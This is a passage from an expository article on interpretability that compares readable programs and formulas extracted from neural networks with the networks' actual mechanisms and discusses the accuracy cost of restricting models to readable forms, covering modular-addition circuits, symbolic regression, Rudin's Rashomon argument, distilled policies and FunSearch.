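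Wetzel concludes that reproducing a network's outputs is different from interpreting the network, and proposes a method that compares gradients. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. Suppose a network's decision depends only on g = x² + 2y², but its output is g³. At x = y = 1, the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of g³ is (54, 108). The second is longer but points in the same direction. Wetzel's method therefore searches for a formula whose gradient points in the same direction as the network's across the data. In the four-input example, it correctly returned the sum of the products.

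In six other tests, each with a single correct formula, the method recovered the exact form four times and a good approximation twice. A direct symbolic search on the labels succeeded three times. The result can still need some interpretation. In one test, the method returned a weighted sum of two inputs, which resembles the true formula only after squaring. The method finds the quantity that the decision depends on, but not the threshold, which takes a separate fit, or the steps the network takes to calculate the quantity.

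### How networks add on a clock face

Fidelity to the internal computation requires a stronger test. Each intermediate value in the program should correspond to something in the network, and changing that part of the network should affect the output as the program predicts. If the bank's rule passed this test, researchers could find a signal in the network that tracks the ratio of income to repayment, alter it, and watch the decision change. Researchers have no generally accepted score for this kind of fidelity. They usually report how much of the network's activity their description accounts for, and what happens when they remove or replace parts of the network.

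Addition on a clock face is the standard test case. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. On a clock with p hours, adding a and b gives (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 113. Their main network had one layer with 512 hidden units and about 227,000 weights. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. The program (a + b) mod 113 therefore matches the network's outputs almost perfectly, and it would be hard to write a shorter one.

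The network, however, does not add the numbers and take a remainder. According to Nanda and colleagues, it uses angles:

1. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), for example through the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
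3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)) for all five values of k and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

For a = 100 and b = 50, the correct answer is c = 37. Then a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the five cosines have equal weight, they total 5. The answer 45 is wrong by 8. Its cosine for k = 14 is 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113, but its cosine for k = 35 is −0.990, and its total is only 1.4. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, total 2.6. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer would win by less than 0.002, so the network needs several values of k to be reliable.

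The researchers found that sums of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, performance got much worse, and when they removed everything else, it improved. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas in sines and cosines raised the network's error measure by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. These interventions are stronger evidence than the close fit because they show that the network depends on these frequencies.

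The network's training also shows how little outputs can reveal about its mechanism. The network first memorised its training pairs and was wrong on most others. The mechanism based on angles then formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's error hardly changed on the training pairs or the others. On the training pairs alone, (a + b) mod 113 would have described the network's outputs perfectly from the memorising stage onwards.

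### Later revisions

The second step of this description soon came into question. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer networks on a clock with 59 hours. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight each input gets. In the other, the weights were fixed and equal. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network multiplied sines and cosines as Nanda and colleagues had described, which they called the Clock algorithm. The second seemed to average the two points on the circle, which they called the Pizza algorithm. Its score for each answer is roughly

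|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the second network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The two algorithms give the same answer in most cases, so comparing final answers would hardly have distinguished them.

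Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers argue that the networks have more in common. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both algorithms as versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the groups share. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. McCracken and colleagues compare the two algorithms to two implementations of breadth-first search that store their data differently.

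In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of circuits, including those in two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the signals entering a group of hidden units formed the flat disc expected from averaging two points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

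The measured differences between the two networks remain. The score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, and much less in the other. Whether the two networks therefore use different algorithms depends on how much detail an algorithm should include.

The finding that these networks use only a few frequencies has held up better. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks that read their inputs one at a time, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how it emerges in simple two-layer networks. Researchers have still had to revise the details several times, even though the networks are tiny and everyone knew the correct answers in advance.

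### From a network to a law of physics

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made networks easier to translate by giving them a structure that resembles physics. They used a graph network, which treats objects such as particles as connected points. One part of the network, the message function, calculates a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. The messages play much the same role as forces.

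In the first version, each message had 100 numbers. The researchers then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + 0.01 × average absolute size of the messages.

This pushes numbers the network doesn't need towards zero. Another version allowed only as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, two or three.

A short message almost has to represent a force. Ignoring mass, the accelerations caused by two neighbours add up, so the part of the network that turns messages into accelerations must give the same result whether it processes two messages together or processes each separately and adds the results. That part must therefore be linear. If a message also has no more numbers than the force has components, each number must be a weighted sum of those components. A message with 100 numbers can contain much else that this part of the network ignores.

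The researchers trained the networks on simulations of four or eight particles. Each part of the network had two hidden layers of 300 units. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula for the strongest number in the messages. The controlled comparison covered four force laws, each in two and three dimensions.

| Version | Fit between messages and true forces (R²) | Laws recovered |
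|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no penalty | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, size penalty | 0.98 to 1.00, but below 0.01 for electric charges | 6 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, statistical penalty | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 or 3 numbers | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

An R² of 1 is a perfect fit. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, one formula was, after rounding and collecting terms,

message = (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r),

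where Δx and Δy are the distances along each axis and r is the total distance. The two components of the true force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), so the message is a blend of both. It is zero when r = 1, the natural length of the spring.

The comparison also shows that networks with very different internal representations can make similar predictions. When the force was inversely proportional to distance in two dimensions, the prediction error was 0.077 for the network without a penalty and 0.079 for the one with the size penalty. But the fit between the strongest messages and the true forces was 0.00 without a penalty and 1.00 with the size penalty.

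Symbolic regression alone failed on the full simulations. Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for each of two nested functions. Searching for both together means trying 10¹⁸ combinations, but if a network has already separated the functions, there are only two billion formulas to try.

The researchers then turned to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter around a halo is, relative to the average, from the halos nearby. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. After training with the size penalty, only one of the 100 numbers in the messages varied appreciably. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave, after the researchers refitted the constants to the data,

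δᵢ = −0.156 + eᵢ / (3.80 + 0.0809Mᵢ),

eᵢ = Σ (0.438 + Mⱼ) / (7.06 + (15.5rᵢⱼ)^20.3).

Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, Mᵢ is the halo's mass, and rᵢⱼ is the distance between halo i and a neighbour j. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers designed by hand using established methods.

Cranmer and colleagues explain that closer neighbours have more influence. Because the exponent is about 20, this influence drops sharply around a distance of about 0.071 in the units of the fit, where it is half its maximum. It is 89% of its maximum at a distance 10% shorter and 13% at a distance 10% longer. The hand-designed formula also adds up masses within a fixed distance, so the two formulas are more alike than they look. They differ in how they use the mass of the halo itself, and the researchers left the physical meaning of such differences to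 later work.

To test generalisation, they repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos. They obtained a formula of the same form and compared its errors with the network's.

| Model | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was worse than the network on the halos used for training but much better on those left out. The comparison uses only one split of one simulation, but finding the same form without the densest halos is some evidence that the form did not arise by chance.

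The formula's lower error also means that it describes the network's outputs poorly. On the densest halos, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892, so their predictions must differ by at least about 0.053 on average. Refitting the formula's constants to the data also loosened its connection to the network, and the researchers report errors against the simulation, not against the network.

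The formula is therefore best understood as a description of the data. Its form comes from inside the network, which is some evidence about the internal computation. But the researchers built the sum over neighbours into the network, so its presence in the formula is not evidence of what the network learned.

### Recovering the algorithm as code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the kind of analysis that Nanda and colleagues had done by hand. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. MIPS has four steps:

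1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights in ways that should leave the network's accuracy unchanged.
3. It groups similar hidden states together and tries to label each group with whole numbers or bits. The network then becomes a finite state machine, a table showing which state follows which.
4. It looks for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them as Python code.

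In the network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four groups, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The resulting program adds the digits in each column and carries a 1 whenever the total is more than 1, as people do on paper. The researchers used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof would also cover the network only if the network's hidden states stayed close to the same four groups on every input, however long.

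MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Current language models would probably do much better, but Michaud and colleagues mainly wanted to show that MIPS could find algorithms without having seen human code. They had excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all the failures came from translating networks into programs. Some networks used continuous quantities instead of distinct states, and in others, noise put a few wrong entries in the table. MIPS could translate a network that keeps a running total modulo 3, but failed for modulo 4 through 8.

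The networks were very small. Their hidden states contained between 1 and 81 numbers, and for 16 tasks a single number was enough.

Even a successful translation leaves some choice about what counts as the network's own algorithm. For the sum of the last five inputs, MIPS produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them up. Without the simplification step, it produced one with starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". Both programs give correct sums. The second is closer to the original weights, but the first makes it clear what the network is doing. The simplification preserves the network's computation and describes the same hidden state in different coordinates.

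Work on larger networks has usually translated only part of the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews two methods for image classifiers. One of them, NeSyFOLD, works on convolutional networks such as VGG16, which has about 138 million weights. It treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as either on or off, learns logical rules from these values, and names each filter after the objects that activate it. One rule classifies a picture as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The rules cover only the step from the last filters to the classification.

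Vision transformers spread information more widely, so the related method NeSyViT replaces the final layer with a new one and trains it to produce values close to 0 or 1. Its rules therefore describe a network that the method has partly rebuilt. One rule classifies a picture as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This may work well when every picture shows a room, but the rule alone would also classify a photograph of a forest as a bathroom.

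Other researchers change the network before training so that it is easier to translate into a program. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues restricted transformers so tightly that software could convert them into Python programs. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In one model, they found a small circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark. It detects the opening mark, distinguishes single from double, and copies the type to the end of the text. One could write this circuit as a program of a few lines, but the program would cover only one small skill among the model's many.

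According to Sawant and Krejčí, most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. GPT-2 Small, a common subject, has about 124 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as Wetzel's network but less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

### Does the mechanism matter?

Whether a program needs to match the network's mechanism depends on how people use it. The programs from PIRL and VIPER replace the networks they imitate. Once a program is driving the car, its differences from the network matter only if they make the driving worse. Similarly, a cosmologist can test the dark-matter formula on new simulations without going back to the network.

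If the network stays in use, a short summary can still be the best way to predict its output. A person can work out (100 + 50) mod 113 in a few seconds, while the method with angles requires calculating five cosines for each of 113 possible answers. Sawant and Krejčí value extracted rules because people can inspect, check and sometimes run them. They describe rule extraction and the study of mechanisms as complementary, because the first tests whether a compact program can summarise the network's behaviour and the second investigates which algorithm the network follows.

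The summary is less useful once something changes inside the network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. The Pizza algorithm predicts where such failures should occur, but the rule (a + b) mod 59 does not, although it described the intact network almost perfectly.

Sawant and Krejčí warn that a readable substitute can also predict a network's outputs by a different method, such as memorised shortcuts, and then fail on unfamiliar data. They discuss this for transcoders, simpler networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model. One proposed remedy is to make the substitute match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. This should help on inputs close to the training data, for the same reason that gradients helped Wetzel. But matching derivatives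 cannot show which mechanism a network uses, because two procedures that compute the same function everywhere also have the same derivatives everywhere. To tell such procedures apart, researchers have to examine and change the intermediate steps.

In the bank's case, a rule about income could therefore be misleading even if it matched the network's decision for every past applicant. If the network actually relies on postcodes, a regulator won't learn that from reading the rule. When people with high incomes move into poorer districts, the network may refuse loans to applicants whom the rule would approve.

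## What restriction costs in performance

To avoid this risk, the bank could discard the network and use the rule about income to make its decisions. The rule would then describe those decisions exactly, but they might be worse. How much worse depends on both the rule and the amount of data, and sometimes the restricted model is more accurate than the network.

### Why a smaller class can do better

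Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on learning. Somebody decides before training which functions in a class are interpretable, and the learner may choose only from those. The analysis holds however that person decides, so the researchers do not need a definition of interpretability. They split a learned model's error on new cases into two parts:

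error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the lowest error that any function in the class achieves. Restriction can never reduce it, because every function in the smaller class also belongs to the larger one. The estimation error is how much the learned model's error exceeds that minimum. It arises because chance patterns in a limited sample can lead the learner to choose a worse function. A smaller class leaves less room for such mistakes, so restriction often lowers the estimation error. If the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises, the restricted model is more accurate.

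Suppose a short formula with 3 adjustable constants competes with a long one with 30, which includes the short one as a special case. Each formula is a weighted sum of fixed terms, and we choose the weights by least squares. If we then test both at the same inputs with fresh noise, the expected squared error is

σ² + b + σ²p/n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, b is the average squared gap between the true curve and the best formula of that form, p is the number of constants and n is the number of measurements. The first two terms are the approximation error, and the third is the estimation error. Let σ² be 1, and let b be 0.05 for the short formula and 0 for the long one.

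| Measurements | Error of short formula | Error of long formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.080 | 1.300 |
| 540 | 1.056 | 1.056 |
| 10,000 | 1.050 | 1.003 |

With fewer than 540 measurements the short formula predicts better, although its form is wrong. With more, the long one does.

For classifiers, Dziugaite and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Once the training examples far outnumber the VC dimension of the larger class, its estimation error is small, so restricting the class can do little to reduce the total error. With less data, restriction can either raise or lower the total error.

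Any smaller class of models can have the same advantage, whether or not the models are readable. Engineers can also constrain a network, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping training early. A fair test therefore compares a readable model with a well-tuned network, not with one that has memorised its training data.

Restriction can also make learning slower. Consider a rule that approves applicants who have an income and savings, or a guarantor and a steady job, or a house and no debts. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that even if some rule with three such groups fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can always find one unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers doubt. A search may therefore miss a short, accurate program even when one exists. One can rewrite the same rule as a list of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 requirements, each combining one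 condition from each group, such as "an income, or a guarantor, or a house". An efficient algorithm can learn lists of this kind, but the list it returns may be long and hard to read.

### When many models are equally accurate

In a well-known paper of 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy generally requires complex methods. He also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which several people give different accounts of a murder. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set of such models as

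R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where F is a class of models, L measures their error, f* is the best of them, and ε is the extra error that people will accept. Interpretability has a price, according to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), only when this set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that restricting a model to an interpretable form often doesn't make it less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim was mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and debts.

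One of the main examples is a data set with 23 facts about each borrower, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition to explain black-box models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares how well different models predict which borrowers will default.

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
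| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the differences between them mean little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that if very different algorithms score about the same on a data set, there are probably many good models, and a simple one may be among them.

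Rudin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one, where distance measures how much the models differ as functions. If four separate balls of radius δ fit inside the set of accurate models, each ball contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are accurate.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about distance. The tree that gave |x − y| to within 0.05 needed about 40,000 leaves, so no small tree is close at that precision. But if the data are so noisy that errors of up to 1 hardly matter, a tree with about 100 leaves is enough, one for each square of a ten-by-ten grid.

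Noise also gives people a reason to choose simpler models. It increases estimation error, so users notice overfitting and move to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. In the example with two formulas, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 increases the number of measurements the long formula needs to match the short one from 540 to 2,160.

Some of Rudin's evidence comes from practice. When Breiman's paper appeared, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) replied that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception. In Rudin's own work on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions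 more than changing the algorithm did.

A complicated model may also perform worse in use than in tests because people make mistakes when entering its inputs. COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS.

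### How far the argument reaches

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems, in which people with identical data can have different outcomes. For example, two borrowers may have the same financial records, yet only one defaults. Image recognition lacks this noise because the image itself determines whether it contains a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language, and classes both as noiseless.

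The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues partly supports this division. When the best model in a large class makes almost no errors, estimation error can shrink much faster as data accumulate. A restricted class that cannot get close to zero error loses this advantage.

But noise cannot be the whole explanation. Predicting the next word of a sentence is a very noisy task, because the words before it seldom determine it, yet large networks are far better at it than any short program. The falling stone is almost free of noise, yet a formula with five nodes describes it best. Whether the inputs are already meaningful probably matters at least as much. A borrower's debt is relevant on its own, while the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a picture contains a chair. In a table, somebody has already done much of the work of turning raw observations into useful quantities.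 One of the FICO inputs is called "ExternalRiskEstimate", which suggests that it comes from another risk model.

The loss in accuracy also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only linear models and the decision trees that computers could find in 1984. Rudin's own simple models include additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. They can be far more accurate than linear models, for example where risk falls with age and then levels off. But for each input, a reader has to study a graph instead of a single number.

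Equally accurate models can also give different explanations. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) stresses that they may process the data in substantially different ways. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one FICO input at a time and measured how much each model's error increased. Scrambling the external risk estimate raised the error by 18% for boosted trees and 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the error by 23% for logistic regression but did not change it for the additive risk model. A bank that uses the additive model can explain its decisions truthfully, but it should not conclude that revolving debt is unrelated to default.

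### Readable models on 216 tables

The largest recent comparison supports part of Rudin's case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data, 137 with numeric answers and 79 with yes-or-no answers. For numeric answers, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines (additive models that may include a few interactions between inputs) and symbolic regression with PySR. The boosting machines ranked first, but the difference between the two methods' scores was not statistically significant. For yes-or-no answers, the boosting machines had a slight lead, and most of the other methods had scores that were hard to tell apart.

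Symbolic regression did especially well on small data sets and less well on large ones. Tripling the time limit from 300 to 900 seconds on ten of the larger data sets made almost no difference. The formulas stayed short however much data there was. The paper attributes this to the rule for choosing among formulas, which penalises length too heavily when there is enough data to support a longer one. The example with two formulas shows the same pattern, since the short one wins only while measurements are scarce.

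The method that searches for the smallest accurate trees took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method, but its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The comparison includes no black-box models, so it doesn't measure how much performance people lose by using a readable model instead of a large network.

### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off for policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. From a public collection, they took networks trained on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, such as landing a spacecraft, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They distilled the networks into smaller policies of four kinds: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose questions compare weighted sums of inputs) and small neural networks. Repeated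 runs with different settings produced about 40,000 policies, with about 35,000 for classic control, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for Atari.

Kohler and colleagues estimated how simulatable each policy was with two measures, without having people read the policies. The time a computer takes to choose an action should reflect the work of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes should reflect the work of reading all of it. Software libraries hide most of this work by running a whole network as a few fast operations, so the researchers first translated every policy into plain Python that carries out one operation at a time. Without the translation, small and large policies of the same kind received almost the same values.

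In the Mountain Car task, for example, a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. One linear policy becomes, with x for position and v for velocity,

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054,

and the car takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5, which is near the bottom of the valley, a velocity of 0.02 gives scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. A velocity of −0.02 gives 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. After a few such trials a reader can see that the policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which makes it rock back and forth until it gets out. The nine constants do not make this obvious.

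The two measures ranked trees and networks differently. By step time, trees were more readable, because a computer follows only one path through a tree. By size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which agrees with Lipton's point about large trees and compact networks. Kohler and colleagues also treat agreement with earlier user studies as support for their measures. But a processor multiplies two decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, while most people take far longer to multiply them. Step time therefore probably understates how hard it is to work through a network or a linear formula by hand.

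| Task | Inputs | Best combination of reward and readability |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | a decision tree |
| LunarLander | 8 | a neural network |
| Seaquest | 180 | none, since no distilled policy solved the game |

The winners on Pong and LunarLander were the same by both measures. On LunarLander, policies could become more readable up to a point without earning less reward. On Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can restrain overfitting, as the error decomposition would predict. Across all tasks, the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be.

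The failure on Seaquest is weaker evidence against symbolic policies than it may appear, because every distilled policy was small, and the neural networks among them failed too. A larger tree or a better training method might have succeeded. But the Atari policies were given the positions of objects, and a tree that had to find the ball in raw pixels would have a much harder task. The study also leaves out programs with loops whose length depends on the situation, because the translated text would change size from one step to the next.

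### Programs that schedule a factory

The driving programs from PIRL were slower than the network they imitated, but a restricted language can give better results than a network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which learns programs for job shop scheduling. Each job is a series of operations that must run in order on particular machines, and each machine can handle only one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

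Factories often use simple rules, such as taking the job with the shortest next operation. A ProRL program chooses between five such rules as work proceeds. Its language is tiny:

E ::= h | if B then E₁ else E₂,

where h is one of the five rules and B tests whether a weighted sum of five quantities, plus a constant, is positive. ProRL changes the program's structure by small random steps and tunes the numbers for each structure by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which numbers to try next. It does not need a trained network to imitate. One program that it found reads:

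if 1.00 + 0.79LD − 0.84AM + 1.20AO − 0.84JD − 1.84ST > 0, take the job with the most work remaining;

else if −1.11 − 0.24LD + 1.66AM + 1.35AO − 1.98JD + 1.46ST > 0, take the job with the fewest operations remaining;

else take the job with the shortest next operation.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how unequal the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the operations' lengths are. The paper calls each of these three a "balance" but defines it as zero when everything is perfectly balanced, so a reader who relies on the names could interpret the program backwards. If the other four quantities are all 0.5, the program stops choosing the job with the most work once ST exceeds about 0.63.

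Hu and colleagues measured how much longer each method's schedules took than the best known schedules for standard test problems.

| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 50 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for each problem | 17.71% | 15.48% | 7.74% |
| Network that chooses between the five rules | 16.96% | 13.95% | 7.06% |
| ProRL program | 9.14% | 5.81% | 1.02% |
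| Neural scheduler that samples whole schedules | 6.50% | 4.90% | 2.10% |
| Conventional solver, one hour | 0.02% | 0.00% | 3.90% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods chose from the same rules and trained for the same number of episodes, and the program did clearly better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. This delay makes it hard for the network to learn which choices helped, while ProRL needs only a measure of how good the finished schedule was. After just 100 episodes, or about 50 seconds of training, ProRL did better than the network that chose between rules.

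However, Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each scheduling problem. Their results show how well ProRL can search for a good schedule for a known problem, but provide little evidence of how one program would handle new orders.

A theorem in the paper describes how performance depends on a program's depth d, the number of conditions on its longest path:

|V*(s) − V(s)| ≤ (L_V + L_Q)/(1 − γ) × cᵈ.

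Here V*(s) is the best possible total reward from situation s, and V(s) is the reward of the best program. L_V and L_Q limit how quickly rewards change between similar situations, and γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The theorem assumes that each condition divides a region of situations into smaller ones, each at most c times as large as the original, where c is below 1. Because the best program can apply a suitable rule in each region, its loss shrinks exponentially as the program gets deeper.

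The guarantee is weak for programs small enough for people to read. If each condition halves the range of one of the five quantities, a program needs five levels to halve all five ranges and 15 to reduce each to an eighth. A program with 15 levels can have 32,768 endings. The theorem also compares the program only with the best policy that uses the same five quantities and five rules, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by limiting the language to them.

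Hu and colleagues limited their programs to a depth of 4 because large programs are hard to understand. A program of that depth can still contain 15 conditions with six numbers each, or 90 numbers. The printed example has two conditions and 12 numbers. They had the language model ChatGPT-4.1 explain that example in words, and left tests with human readers to future work.

### Leaving the hard part to a network

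A short program that cannot do a whole task can still do part of it. The program that looks for a cat on a table leaves perception to a network, which keeps the program short but makes its primitives opaque. In other systems the network carries out actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes three projects in which a symbolic planner chooses steps and a learned policy performs each one. A person can read why such a robot plans to fetch a key before opening a door, but cannot read why its hand missed the handle, because the learned policy controls the movement.

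Of the 54 works in the survey that learn an understandable policy directly, 20 use such a hierarchy, four use a policy written entirely as an equation, and three use one written entirely as a program. Many of the 20 were designed to improve performance rather than to provide explanations.

Another compromise divides the cases instead of the steps. In 2019 Tong Wang proposed hybrid rule sets, in which readable rules handle the cases where they are about as accurate as a black box, and the black box handles the rest. Suppose a bank's rules handle 60% of applicants and are right 90% of the time, while the black box would have been right 91% of the time on the same applicants. The bank loses 0.6 percentage points of accuracy overall, and the other 40% of applicants get no readable reason. The loss in accuracy is easy to state, but the hardest decisions, where people may most want a reason, are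 likely to be among those left to the black box.

### Language models that search for programs

If search is the obstacle, a better search method could reduce the loss in performance without loosening the limit on length. In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for programs. A person writes the outline of a program and a way to score its results, but leaves one function open. The model receives some of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one. FunSearch runs and scores the new version, adds it to the pool if it is good, and repeats the cycle, often up to a million times. When several versions score the same, FunSearch tends to pick the shorter ones as examples for the model.

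One task was to pack items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A standard method puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. On a test with 100,000 items, this method exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and the best FunSearch program exceeded it by 0.03%. The researchers could see from the program's code that it uses the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise chooses one with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill.

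In another task, reading the code led to a further result. FunSearch was looking for large sets of points with a certain property, and the researchers noticed that one program treated the coordinates in groups of three, which revealed a symmetry in the set it had built. They then searched only for sets with that symmetry and found a better one in a higher dimension. However, these readers were expert mathematicians and computer scientists who had designed the search.

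AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole files of code instead of a single function. One of its results is still very short. It helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres by giving each possible placement a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that needs 10% of both gets −2.2, and one that needs 40% of both gets −2.8. A job that needs 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory gets −4.75. The formula therefore strongly favours placements that use both resources evenly, so that a machine does not run out of memory while its processors stand idle. Google reports that it recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. According to the researchers, it also performed better than a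 policy from deep reinforcement learning, and they valued it for being easier to interpret and debug.

Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch in 2025 to model how humans, rats and fruit flies learn which choices bring rewards. For each species, the best programs predicted behaviour more accurately than the leading hand-written models. The researchers present the programs as readable hypotheses about how the animals learn, but they based that judgment on their own reading. A program can also predict behaviour accurately without following the same steps as the brain.

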